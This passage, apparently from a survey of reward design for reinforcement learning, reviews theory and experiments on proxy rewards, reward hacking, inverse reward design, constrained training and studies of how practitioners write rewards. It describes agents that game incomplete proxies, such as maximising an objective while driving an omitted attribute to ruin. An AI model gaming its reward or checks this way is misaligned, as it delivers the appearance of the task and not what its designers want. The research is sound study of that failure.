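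People nevertheless manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She expects that if she broke it, she would be charged, lose her reputation, or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded by the same formula knocks the vase over. A penalty for disturbing things would not solve the problem, because the right action depends on the circumstances. The boxes might hold urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that writing a community's norms into a machine was as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjectured that agents would need to be able to consult norms outside their reward function, as the worker does.

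### How much an omission can cost

None of this shows that omissions do much damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions even one omission is eventually ruinous. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The designer cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases.
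- The proxy counts fewer than L attributes, and it rises whenever one of those increases.
- The agent keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest value that the resources allow.

Under the theorem, optimisation will eventually push the true value down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that the states which are both feasible and at least that good form a closed, bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the typical case where this holds. If the second condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which the result does not hold.

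As a small example, let a be how quickly a car arrives, b how comfortable the ride is, and c how much room the car leaves for others. The three share 12 units of resources, so a + b + c = 12. The true value is ln a + ln b + ln c, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before. The designer leaves out c.

| a | b | c | Proxy (ln a + ln b) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
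| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |

The proxy rises from each row of the table to the next. An inspector who checks the car at (4, 4, 4) finds nothing wrong, because the proxy and the true value have both risen and the 12 units are divided in the best possible way. From there to the last row, the proxy gains 0.78 while the true value loses 2.22. The proxy cannot exceed 3.58, but the true value falls without limit as c approaches zero.

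Leaving out c was reasonable at the start, because at (2, 2, 8) an extra unit of c is worth only about 1/8, while an extra unit of a or b is worth about 1/2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that small improvements in the proxy also improve the true value if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the margin and the agent wastes nothing. Early tests can therefore be accurate but still be a poor guide to what happens after much more training.

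Even a crude minimum for c would prevent most of the damage, but the designer has to think of c to set one. If she requires c to be at least 3, for example, the agent stops at (4.5, 4.5, 3), where the true value is 4.11, close to the best possible 4.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider remedies that need less foresight. One is to make the agent leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the example, this fixes c at 8 and leaves 4 units for a and b. The car already divides those units in the best way, so it can't improve. Another remedy is for the designer to revise the proxy regularly. If she repeatedly lets the agent trade the attribute that matters most at the margin against the one that matters least, and holds the rest fixed, the process converges on the best outcome. But to choose the pair, she must know how much every attribute currently matters, including those she has never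 written down.

The model assumes that the proxy is incomplete. So does *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), on the premise that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. Arguments like McCarthy's and Polanyi's give reasons to believe this. A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that the true reward does not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that is correct everywhere except in one state, which is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The proxy gives that state one-twentieth of the goal's reward. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long period without reward, so it gets a higher average reward by staying in the intermediate state forever.

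### When a proxy cannot be gamed

A cautious designer might look for a proxy reward that training can keep raising without ever lowering the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no two policies allow this, the proxy is unhackable.

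One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. As a rule of thumb, a designer can omit details if together they matter no more than any single detail she includes.

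This no longer holds once the robot may act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, the owner gets 1.5 and the proxy gives 0.5. If it cleans only the attic, both values are 1. The owner does better under the first policy, but the proxy ranks the second higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment where all policies are available, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance.

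The condition is so demanding because a policy's total reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If two directions differ even slightly, an agent that can adjust its frequencies freely can raise one total while lowering the other. Suppose a designer gives speed and smoothness a weight of 1 each, but her proxy lowers the weight on smoothness to 0.9. A change that gains 1 unit of speed and loses 1.05 of smoothness raises the proxy by 0.055 and lowers the true value by 0.05.

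The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction, which is all the proof requires. The same is true of a constraint such as a ceiling on expected cost. The ceiling removes some policies, but if any policy stays strictly below it, small adjustments to that policy remain possible. The proxy is then still hackable among the permitted policies unless it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two rewards is constant. A constraint can limit how bad the outcome gets, as the floor on c did, without making the proxy safe to maximise.

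### Which policies, and how hard the search

The result is different when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy then always exists, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. If a car has four fixed driving modes, for example, a panel of passengers could compare all six pairs. A neural network that adjusts probabilities continuously is much closer to the earlier case, where the theorem rules out imperfect proxies. This contrast is an argument for giving an agent fewer options where the task permits.

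Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. It counts a loss of 0.05 the same as a disaster, and it includes disagreements in the harmless direction, such as when a dishwashing robot could earn more true reward by solving climate change. Training visits only some policies, so hackability doesn't mean that hacking will occur, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will visit a harmful policy.

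*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more loosely, by comparing the trained agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs only when the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour but the agent trained on it does worse than the base policy by the true reward. If (2, 2, 8) is the base in the earlier example, hacking starts when a and b pass about 5.46, although the true value has been falling since they passed 4. Guarantees are easier to prove under this definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for its method of correcting a proxy. But an agent can meet such a guarantee and still lose most of its earlier gains, as long as it does better than the base policy.

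Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem likewise assumes an agent that optimises the proxy as far as possible. Real training runs stop when time or money runs out, and many produce mediocre policies. In the example, an agent too weak to get past (4, 4, 4) would be ideal. But the proxy doesn't mark that point, and a better algorithm or a larger budget would take the agent past it. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed. A weak optimiser may therefore protect a designer for years, but she can't count on that after an upgrade.

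### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these results concern agents that take the written formula as the definition of success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that treats the formula as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths, avoiding grass where possible, and tests it only on dirt and grass. After deployment, the robot meets lava, which the formula does not penalise, so a robot that follows the formula literally may drive into it.

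Alice's formula worked where she tested it, but so would many others. A formula with a huge penalty for lava would have produced identical behaviour, because there was no lava to avoid. The robot should therefore consider both equally compatible with what she wrote. Let v be the weights that Alice wrote for each type of terrain, and w a guess at the weights she really has in mind. Let φ(v) be how much of each terrain a robot trained on v crosses, on average, in the test environment. The probability of w, given v, is then

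P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ(v′)).

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. The product w·φ(v) is how good the tested behaviour would be if w were Alice's true aim, and β is how competent the robot assumes she is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every formula v′ she could have written. So a guess w gains probability if v would have been a good choice, compared with the alternatives, had w been her true aim.

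The test ground has no lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every formula. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). As long as the prior treats lava separately from other terrain, Alice's formula doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. The robot does learn about grass, because formulas that treat grass differently lead to different routes.

The robot still has to use its uncertainty when it plans. Suppose that a short route takes five steps and crosses one patch of lava, a detour takes nine steps, and each step scores −1. The robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for the lava. A planner that uses the average value, 0, ignores this uncertainty and takes the short route, which scores −5 against the detour's −9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The short route could score −15,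 so the robot takes the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grid maps, with no lava in the training maps and 5% lava in the test maps. Robots that used the method drove into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because the behaviour it reasons from was planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements. It therefore had to both find a weighted sum that fitted this behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about that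 sum. The experiments had no human designers, and in the simplest tests the program picked the written reward at random. The results therefore show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often real designers err in the way it assumes.

The method relies on substantial assumptions. The robot must know which environment the designer had in mind, and its set of guesses must contain something close to her true aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums of features, and note that if the features were the colours of the ground, probably no weighted sum would represent what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of possible rewards over which Bayesian inference is feasible, but the set must still contain the true reward. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of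 gold.

Inverse reward design also relies on the designer having judged the training behaviour well. If the car tailgates during tests and nobody notices, the method treats the written formula as evidence that tailgating is acceptable. It can deal with lava, which was absent from the tests, but not with attribute c, which was present but not measured. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several training environments and combines them into one estimate of her aim. This gives her more chances to reveal what she cares about, but the calculation assumes that, given her true aim, her mistakes in one environment are independent of her mistakes in the others. A designer who never thinks about cyclists would probably violate this assumption by leaving them out of every reward.

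## Experiments on penalty weights and on experts who design rewards

Theory gives reasons to expect mistakes in hand-written objectives but doesn't measure how often capable people make them or how much work it takes to avoid them. Some experimenters have coded a few simple requirements and searched for penalty weights that make an agent respect them. Others have watched people trained in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small task, and worked out what an agent would learn from those rewards.

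### A search through 399 training runs

Roy and colleagues built a small arena where a video-game character has to reach a green tile. The character gets a reward of 1 for reaching the tile, plus a small reward for getting closer. It must also look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and keep its energy above a set minimum 99% of the time. A game engine can detect all of these, so the experiment isolates the designer's choice of weights.

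Roy and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for every step in which the character broke a requirement. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each combination, they trained an agent for 3 million steps and tested it over 1,000 episodes (separate attempts at the task).

| Requirements in force | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
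| Marker | 7 | All seven agents met the requirement, and many also did well on the main task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two agents met both requirements and did well on the main task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | No agent met all three and did well on the main task |

Looking at a marker barely interferes with walking, so almost any penalty works. Lava is much more of an obstacle. The agent ignores the requirement if the penalty is too low and neglects the tile if it is too high. The two successful pairs of penalties were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. Each new requirement also multiplies the number of runs in the search by seven, so five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

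The result for three requirements shows that a large search can fail completely even when somebody has already defined every requirement correctly. It does not prove that no suitable weights exist. Seven values are a coarse grid, and a good combination may lie between them. Each combination also got only one agent, which may have been unlucky, and 3 million steps may be too few for three requirements at once. An experienced engineer would not search blindly either, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search can reduce the work.

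### Frequencies in place of weights

Roy and colleagues replaced the fixed penalties with limits on how often each behaviour may occur, and used Lagrange multipliers to find the weights. Because each cost is 0 or 1, a designer can also easily ask for the opposite behaviour by swapping the zeros and ones. Turning an ordinary penalty into a bonus, by contrast, can have side effects. An agent that receives a bonus at every step may put off finishing the task, while one that receives a penalty at every step may try to end the episode as soon as possible.

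They tested the method with five requirements, adding limits on speed and on time spent off the ground. When they imposed one requirement at a time, the agent learned to meet it and reach the tile within 3 million steps. When they imposed all five together, adjusting the weights automatically was not enough. The agent met the requirements but failed at the main task, even after 10 million steps. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that satisfied the constraints, and it was very hard to change that behaviour without breaking one of them.

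Part of the trouble is that the multiplier on an unmet constraint keeps growing. To show this, Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that training collapsed. Their correction makes all the weights share a fixed total:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

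Here zₖ is the number that training adjusts for constraint k, and a₀ is a constant that reserves a share for the main reward. The weights on the constraints and the main reward always add up to 1, so one constraint can dominate without making the updates too large. In the same test, training with these weights stayed stable.

But when the weights have a fixed total, several unmet constraints take up nearly all of it and leave the agent little reason to head for the tile. Roy and colleagues therefore added success as a further constraint, requiring the agent to reach the tile in 99% of episodes. They also set the main reward's weight to the larger of its own share and the multiplier on the success constraint, a method they call a bootstrap constraint. With it, the agent met all five requirements and reached the tile. It also learned much faster than an agent with an ordinary success constraint,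 because the main reward guides it at every step, while success comes only at the end.

The method also worked on a much larger map with hills, buildings and pads that throw the character into the air. The agent had to meet four requirements and needed up to 50 million steps. For this map, Roy and colleagues lowered the required success rate to 80% but tightened the limit on lava to 0.1% of steps.

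The comparison with fixed penalties is uneven because each agent in the grid search trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five requirements trained for 10 million. A fairer test would train the agents with fixed penalties for 10 million steps too. However, the 343 runs used about a billion steps in total, roughly a hundred times as many as one run of the new method. For a designer with a limited budget, that difference probably matters more than whether some untested penalty would have worked.

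### What the designers still had to write

Roy and colleagues no longer chose penalty weights, but they still had to write a detector for each requirement. The program had to determine whether the character was in lava, on the ground, over the speed limit or low on energy. To test whether the character was looking at the marker, it checked whether the marker lay within a cone of fixed angle in front of the character. This test is a proxy, since a character facing a marker hidden behind a wall would presumably still pass.

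The agent also needed enough information to meet the requirements. Its observations in the arena were 53 numbers, including the direction of the marker, 25 probes of the surrounding ground for lava, and how often it had broken each requirement so far in the episode. The designers also had to choose thresholds, such as allowing the character to be off the ground in up to 40% of steps.

Some of the tuning moved to the algorithm's settings. In early trials, updating the multipliers very often from old data made them overshoot, so Roy and colleagues had to find an update schedule that worked. The step size for these updates was 0.03 in the arena and 0.00005 on the large map, a 600-fold difference. An engineer who can specify behaviour simply by how often it should occur may therefore still need a specialist to make the training work.

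Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a further complication when they applied the approach to group relative policy optimisation, a method developers use to fine-tune large language models. The method samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The obvious way to add constraints, subtracting the weighted costs from the reward before standardising, makes the standard deviation depend on every multiplier, so raising one changes the influence of all the others.

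Their analysis shows that a cost with multiplier λₖ has an effective weight of λₖσₖ/σ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and σ is that of the combined score. Suppose the agent touches lava once and runs low on battery five times in ten attempts. The standard deviations of the two costs are 0.3 and 0.5, so with equal multipliers the battery cost has about 1.7 times the effective weight of the lava cost. Girgis and colleagues avoid this imbalance by standardising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. They note that this does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective, but it gives a steadier learning signal.

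Girgis and colleagues compared the two versions on a ten-by-ten grid where a fifth of the squares were lava and the agent had to recharge a battery. With a threshold of 1% for each cost, standardising separately made learning more stable. They report that it also improved adherence to constraints, with equal or better task performance, on this grid, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task. These results extend the evidence beyond game characters, but the designer still supplies the yes-or-no costs and their thresholds.

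### How designers find a reward

Most designers choose rewards by trial and error rather than by systematic search. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that this matches Knox and colleagues' review of driving rewards, which also found that reward shaping was common. Shaping adds rewards for intermediate progress so that an agent learns faster, but careless shaping can change which behaviour scores best.

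These surveys are small, and they describe how people work without measuring how good the results are. Booth and colleagues examined the results of trial and error using a simulated task called Hungry Thirsty, whose goal is easy to state exactly. The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. At each of 200 steps, an agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and has to return to the water to drink. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

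The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues list them in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] expresses the goal directly, since the agent receives 1 for every step without hunger. The task is unusual in having such a clear standard for checking a reward. There is no agreed measure, for example, for checking the reward of a car that should not drive aggressively.

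### The same reward under different algorithms

Booth and colleagues first tested whether a reward that works in one training set-up also works in another. They built rewards by giving each of the four combinations one of nine values between −1 and 1, and discarded those that obviously taught the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196. For each reward they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training.

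Next they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's place in one ranking gave almost no information about its place in another. In 1,000 further trials, agents trained on the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged between about 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 when it was 0.8.

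A second test used 107 rewards that participants in the study described below had written by hand. Each reward taught the right behaviour at least when food and water were close together. Booth and colleagues tested them with Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks. Of the six pairs of algorithms, only one had a tau above 0.2. For that pair, the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], which simply states the goal, came first in both rankings.

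Some of this is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best under a given reward. Random variation between training runs also pulls tau towards zero, especially with only ten runs per reward. One of the 107 rewards averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over its first ten runs with a particular algorithm. After 30 further runs, Booth and colleagues put its average between about 95,000 and 183,000. The low correlations therefore probably overstate the instability. But some differences were far too large to be noise. With another algorithm, the same reward averaged only 107 steps in the first ten runs, and it also did much worse than with the first algorithm in the 30 that followed.

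An engineer who edits the reward after watching an agent fail may therefore be compensating for the learning rate rather than correcting a misstated goal. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward to define the task and a separate one to aid training, which can change with the algorithm.

### Thirty people and four numbers

For the main study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities. They call the participants experts, but the standard was fairly low, since passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were doctoral students, five were research master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates.

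Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. Each received 40 dollars, plus a 10-dollar bonus if their final agent ranked in the top ten. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor. For every placement of food and water, they checked whether this policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the real goal did. An unlucky training run could not affect the result.

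| Grid | Participants | Reward correct with food and water in adjacent corners | Reward correct with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six by six | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Four by four | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 14 |

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task in every layout, even though [0, 0, 1, 1] would have been correct and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping that the task did not need.

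Participants often didn't see the failures in the layouts they were given. The program chose new positions for the food and water for each new agent. If all placements were equally likely, a third of them put the food and water in opposite corners, which was the hard case, so a participant who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing it. A car company that tests a reward only on the roads near its offices can miss failures in the same way.

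The 53% figure should be interpreted with care because the bonus depended on how well the agent performed, not on whether the reward function was correct in every layout. A participant with only an hour may reasonably have accepted a reward function that seemed to work. Professionals with more time might have caught more errors, but they also face tasks with far more than four numbers to set, and they usually have no exact measure of success to check against.

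### Drinking water forever

The participants' comments help explain these mistakes. Most participants (83%) at some point set the reward values by judging how good it was to be in each situation. Participant P25 reasoned this way and assigned 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1.0 to being both. These values look sensible as a description of how pleasant each situation is, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever.

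A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that food and water are nine steps apart, as in the hardest layout of the small grid. An agent at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps to the food, or 2.7. It can then eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns about 10. On the nine steps back it is both hungry and thirsty, and it loses 9. The trip takes 28 steps and earns about 3.7. If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns about 0.3 a step, or 8.4 over the same period. Real trips earn even less, because on a nine-step walk the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives.

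P25 had ranked the situations, but an agent maximises its total reward over time. It can sometimes collect more reward by staying in a mildly good situation indefinitely than by passing through a bad one to reach an excellent one. Booth and colleagues call designing rewards by ranking situations myopic, and identify it as the main cause of the incorrect rewards. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

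Knowing the principle did not guarantee a correct reward. Participant P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which has this fault. The same rough calculation shows why the fault was easy to miss.

| Distance between food and water | Length of round trip | Total for P23's agent if it makes the trip | Total if it stays and drinks |
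|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 16 steps | 11.35 | 8 |
| 9 steps | 28 steps | 14.05 | 14 |

At three steps the trip is clearly better. At nine steps the two totals are almost equal, and staying comes out ahead because thirst interrupts some trips. Booth and colleagues found that P23's reward was indeed correct with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. A designer can't find this fault by looking at the four numbers alone and has to work through the sums for every layout or watch an agent in a layout where the reward fails.

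The participants did not always have a reason for their numbers. Half of them identified a specific error at least once before changing a reward, but others guessed. One participant, P28, gave clear reasons for the best and worst situations but said of another situation, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value". On average, participants tried 4.1 different rewards.

### Better rewards that designers threw away

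Twenty-two participants tried more than one reward and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues reran every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. Fifteen of the 22, or 68%, had discarded a reward that did substantially better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. For instance, with one algorithm, P20's submitted reward of [−5, 15, 5, 100] averaged 1,031 steps without hunger, while the [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] that P20 had discarded averaged 138,092.

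Booth and colleagues describe this as overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data closely but fails on new data. Their evidence is weaker here than in the computational tests. They counted any difference of at least 20,000 steps, or 2% of a full training run of a million steps. With about four rewards and three algorithms per person, some gaps of that size could arise by chance. The measure also ignores which algorithm the participant used, so somebody who simply made a bad choice would count as having overfitted. An engineer who will only use one algorithm may not mind if the reward works badly with others. The result is still a warning to anyone who copies a published reward into a new system, or keeps an old reward after upgrading the training software.

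### Tools that help designers

Several groups have tested whether better tools lead to better rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* tested its method, in which people write a separate reward for each environment. It recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Thirty participants set the weights for a robot crossing five grid maps with different types of terrain. Another 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Participants moved sliders and could see the resulting path.

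Across the two tasks, participants took an average of 51% less time when they set the weights for each environment separately. The combined reward also lost 70% less value on new environments than a single reward designed for all the original environments at once. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five the designer had to consider every terrain type at once anyway. The experimenters controlled the comparison by showing participants the desired path and asking them to reproduce it, which removed a large part of a real designer's job, deciding what the robot should do.

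He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, addressed the problem of untested layouts. Their program builds on inverse reward design and proposes the new environment that would reveal most about what the designer wants. They tried it with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who spent four rounds revising the reward for a simulated car that had to change lanes among other vehicles and obstacles. The program chose new traffic scenes for them, either at random or by how informative or crowded the scenes were.

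To compare the rewards, He and Dragan wrote seven tests for bad driving, such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The rewards that experts designed with the most informative scenes led to the fewest violations on average. Crowded scenes were less useful, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with the difficulties they posed. In a separate experiment with simulated designers, the agent crashed in one of the revealing scenes, a nearly empty road with two other cars.

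The seven tests that He and Dragan wrote were incomplete, even though the two were studying faulty rewards. Some of the driving that the experts rated worst passed all seven, including cases where the car narrowly missed another vehicle. He and Dragan point out that tailgating would also pass. They did not turn the tests into constraints, partly because a violation is sometimes right, as when a car brakes hard at the sight of an accident.

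Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues propose a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, for checking a reward against a person's judgments before any training. The person ranks several examples of behaviour, the program ranks the same examples by their total reward, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs ranked in the same order by both, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

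In their example, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving that is safe 90% of the time and ends in a crash otherwise averages 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A designer can see from the score that the crash penalty is too small without having to train a car.

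Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Without the score, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". With the score, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% if they also saw a chart comparing the two rankings. But the score was based on a ranking that came from the same measure of success that determined which reward was better, so it nearly revealed the answer. In practice somebody has to produce the ranking, and the researchers did not count the time this takes.

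In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a harder task to eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate. They tuned the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the total reward for each clip, and six also saw the alignment score.

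Agents trained on the rewards from the group with the score touched down on the pad in 63% of landings on average, compared with 20% for the five people without it. The standard error of the lower figure is also 20 percentage points, about the largest possible for five success rates with that average, which implies that one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never worked. One more successful reward would have doubled the group's average. Muslimani and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but with so few people its size is very uncertain. The work was also still laborious, as participants made an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it. Training agents would have taken too long for a live session, so neither group could watch an agent trained on its weights before submitting them.

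### How much training in the field helps

These studies give some support to the view that designing a reward takes specialised skill, but they do not test it directly, because none gave the same task to trained designers and laypeople. The Mechanical Turk participants managed to tune weights, but they had sliders, a few ready-made features, a picture of the right answer and a planner that showed the effect of each change. Booth's participants had to predict what a learning algorithm would do with their reward values, or train an agent to find out. The difference between the two sets of results could come from the tasks as easily as from the people.

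The closest comparison between experts and non-experts is indirect. Booth and colleagues cite Knox and Stone (2015), who found that people without expertise are similarly short-sighted when they reward an agent by hand, attending to its latest behaviour rather than the total. If trained people make the same mistake, a course in reinforcement learning may not prevent it. The course could still make the mistake less common, but measuring by how much would require a study with both groups.

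Trained people also differ widely. Three of the 11 practitioners in the 2025 study made every choice correctly without help, while most of the others did no better than chance. Years of practice might explain such differences, but the samples are too small to tell, and most of Booth's participants were students.

In all of these experiments, the researchers also supplied the features. Participants decided how much hunger, distance or fuel should count, but they didn't have to work out how a program could recognise hunger. For a requirement such as "don't drive aggressively", an engineer first has to write the code that recognises aggressive driving, and experience may matter most in that step.

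## Experiments in making agents behave like humans

A designer who wants an agent to behave like a human has no target score, unlike the participants who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Some researchers have listed habits that look unhuman, then limited or penalised each one. Others have trained a model on recordings of people or animals and used its output as part of the reward.

### A speed limit for AlphaStar

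AlphaStar is a program that DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players build and command armies. Speed matters in the game, and players measure it in actions per minute. *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaStar without a limit sometimes peaked at 900 or even 1,500 actions a minute, while human players reach 600 at most. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) argues that the game's design assumes human limits on speed and reaction time, and that removing them changes the nature of the game. DeepMind therefore made AlphaStar play with delays and a cap on its actions, and the paper reports that AlphaStar's peak rates were then substantially lower than those of people. The news site DVHardware gives the cap as 22 non-duplicated actions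 every five seconds, or 264 a minute.

A cap like this is easy to write and needs no training, because a counter can enforce it. But it limits only one way a program can differ from a person. On its own, it would even let the agent take all 22 actions in a single second, a rate of 1,320 a minute. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* largely agrees with the many observers who complained that AlphaStar won by being faster and more accurate than any human. It adds that counting actions doesn't measure how precisely a player clicks, how many of the actions belong to combat, or how the player controls the camera. DeepMind (2019) made AlphaStar view the game through a camera, as people do, and worked out stronger limits on its actions with a professional player, Dario "TLO" Wünsch. So even for a single game, the designers needed several rules and an expert's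 help.

### Penalties for shaking and spinning

Ho and colleagues noticed that high-scoring agents in 3D games often shook from side to side or spun on the spot. Both movements help an agent search for objects, but people seldom make them, partly because they are tiring. Human players find these movements unsettling to watch.

To penalise shaking, Ho and colleagues count the reversals in the agent's last eight horizontal actions, where a reversal is a left followed by a right, or a right followed by a left, ignoring any pauses between them. They divide the count by seven, the largest number possible. For example, left, left, right, pause, left, right, right, right contains three reversals, so it has a shaking cost of 3/7. The spinning cost is 1 whenever the agent turns a full circle in one direction. The total cost is the shaking cost plus α times the spinning cost, with α set to 1 in their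 first experiment.

The standard approach would be to maximise the score subject to a ceiling on this cost. Ho and colleagues object that nobody knows where to put the ceiling without experimenting. An agent needs to shake a little to collect objects efficiently, and a ceiling that is too low can stall training. They therefore swapped the two roles:

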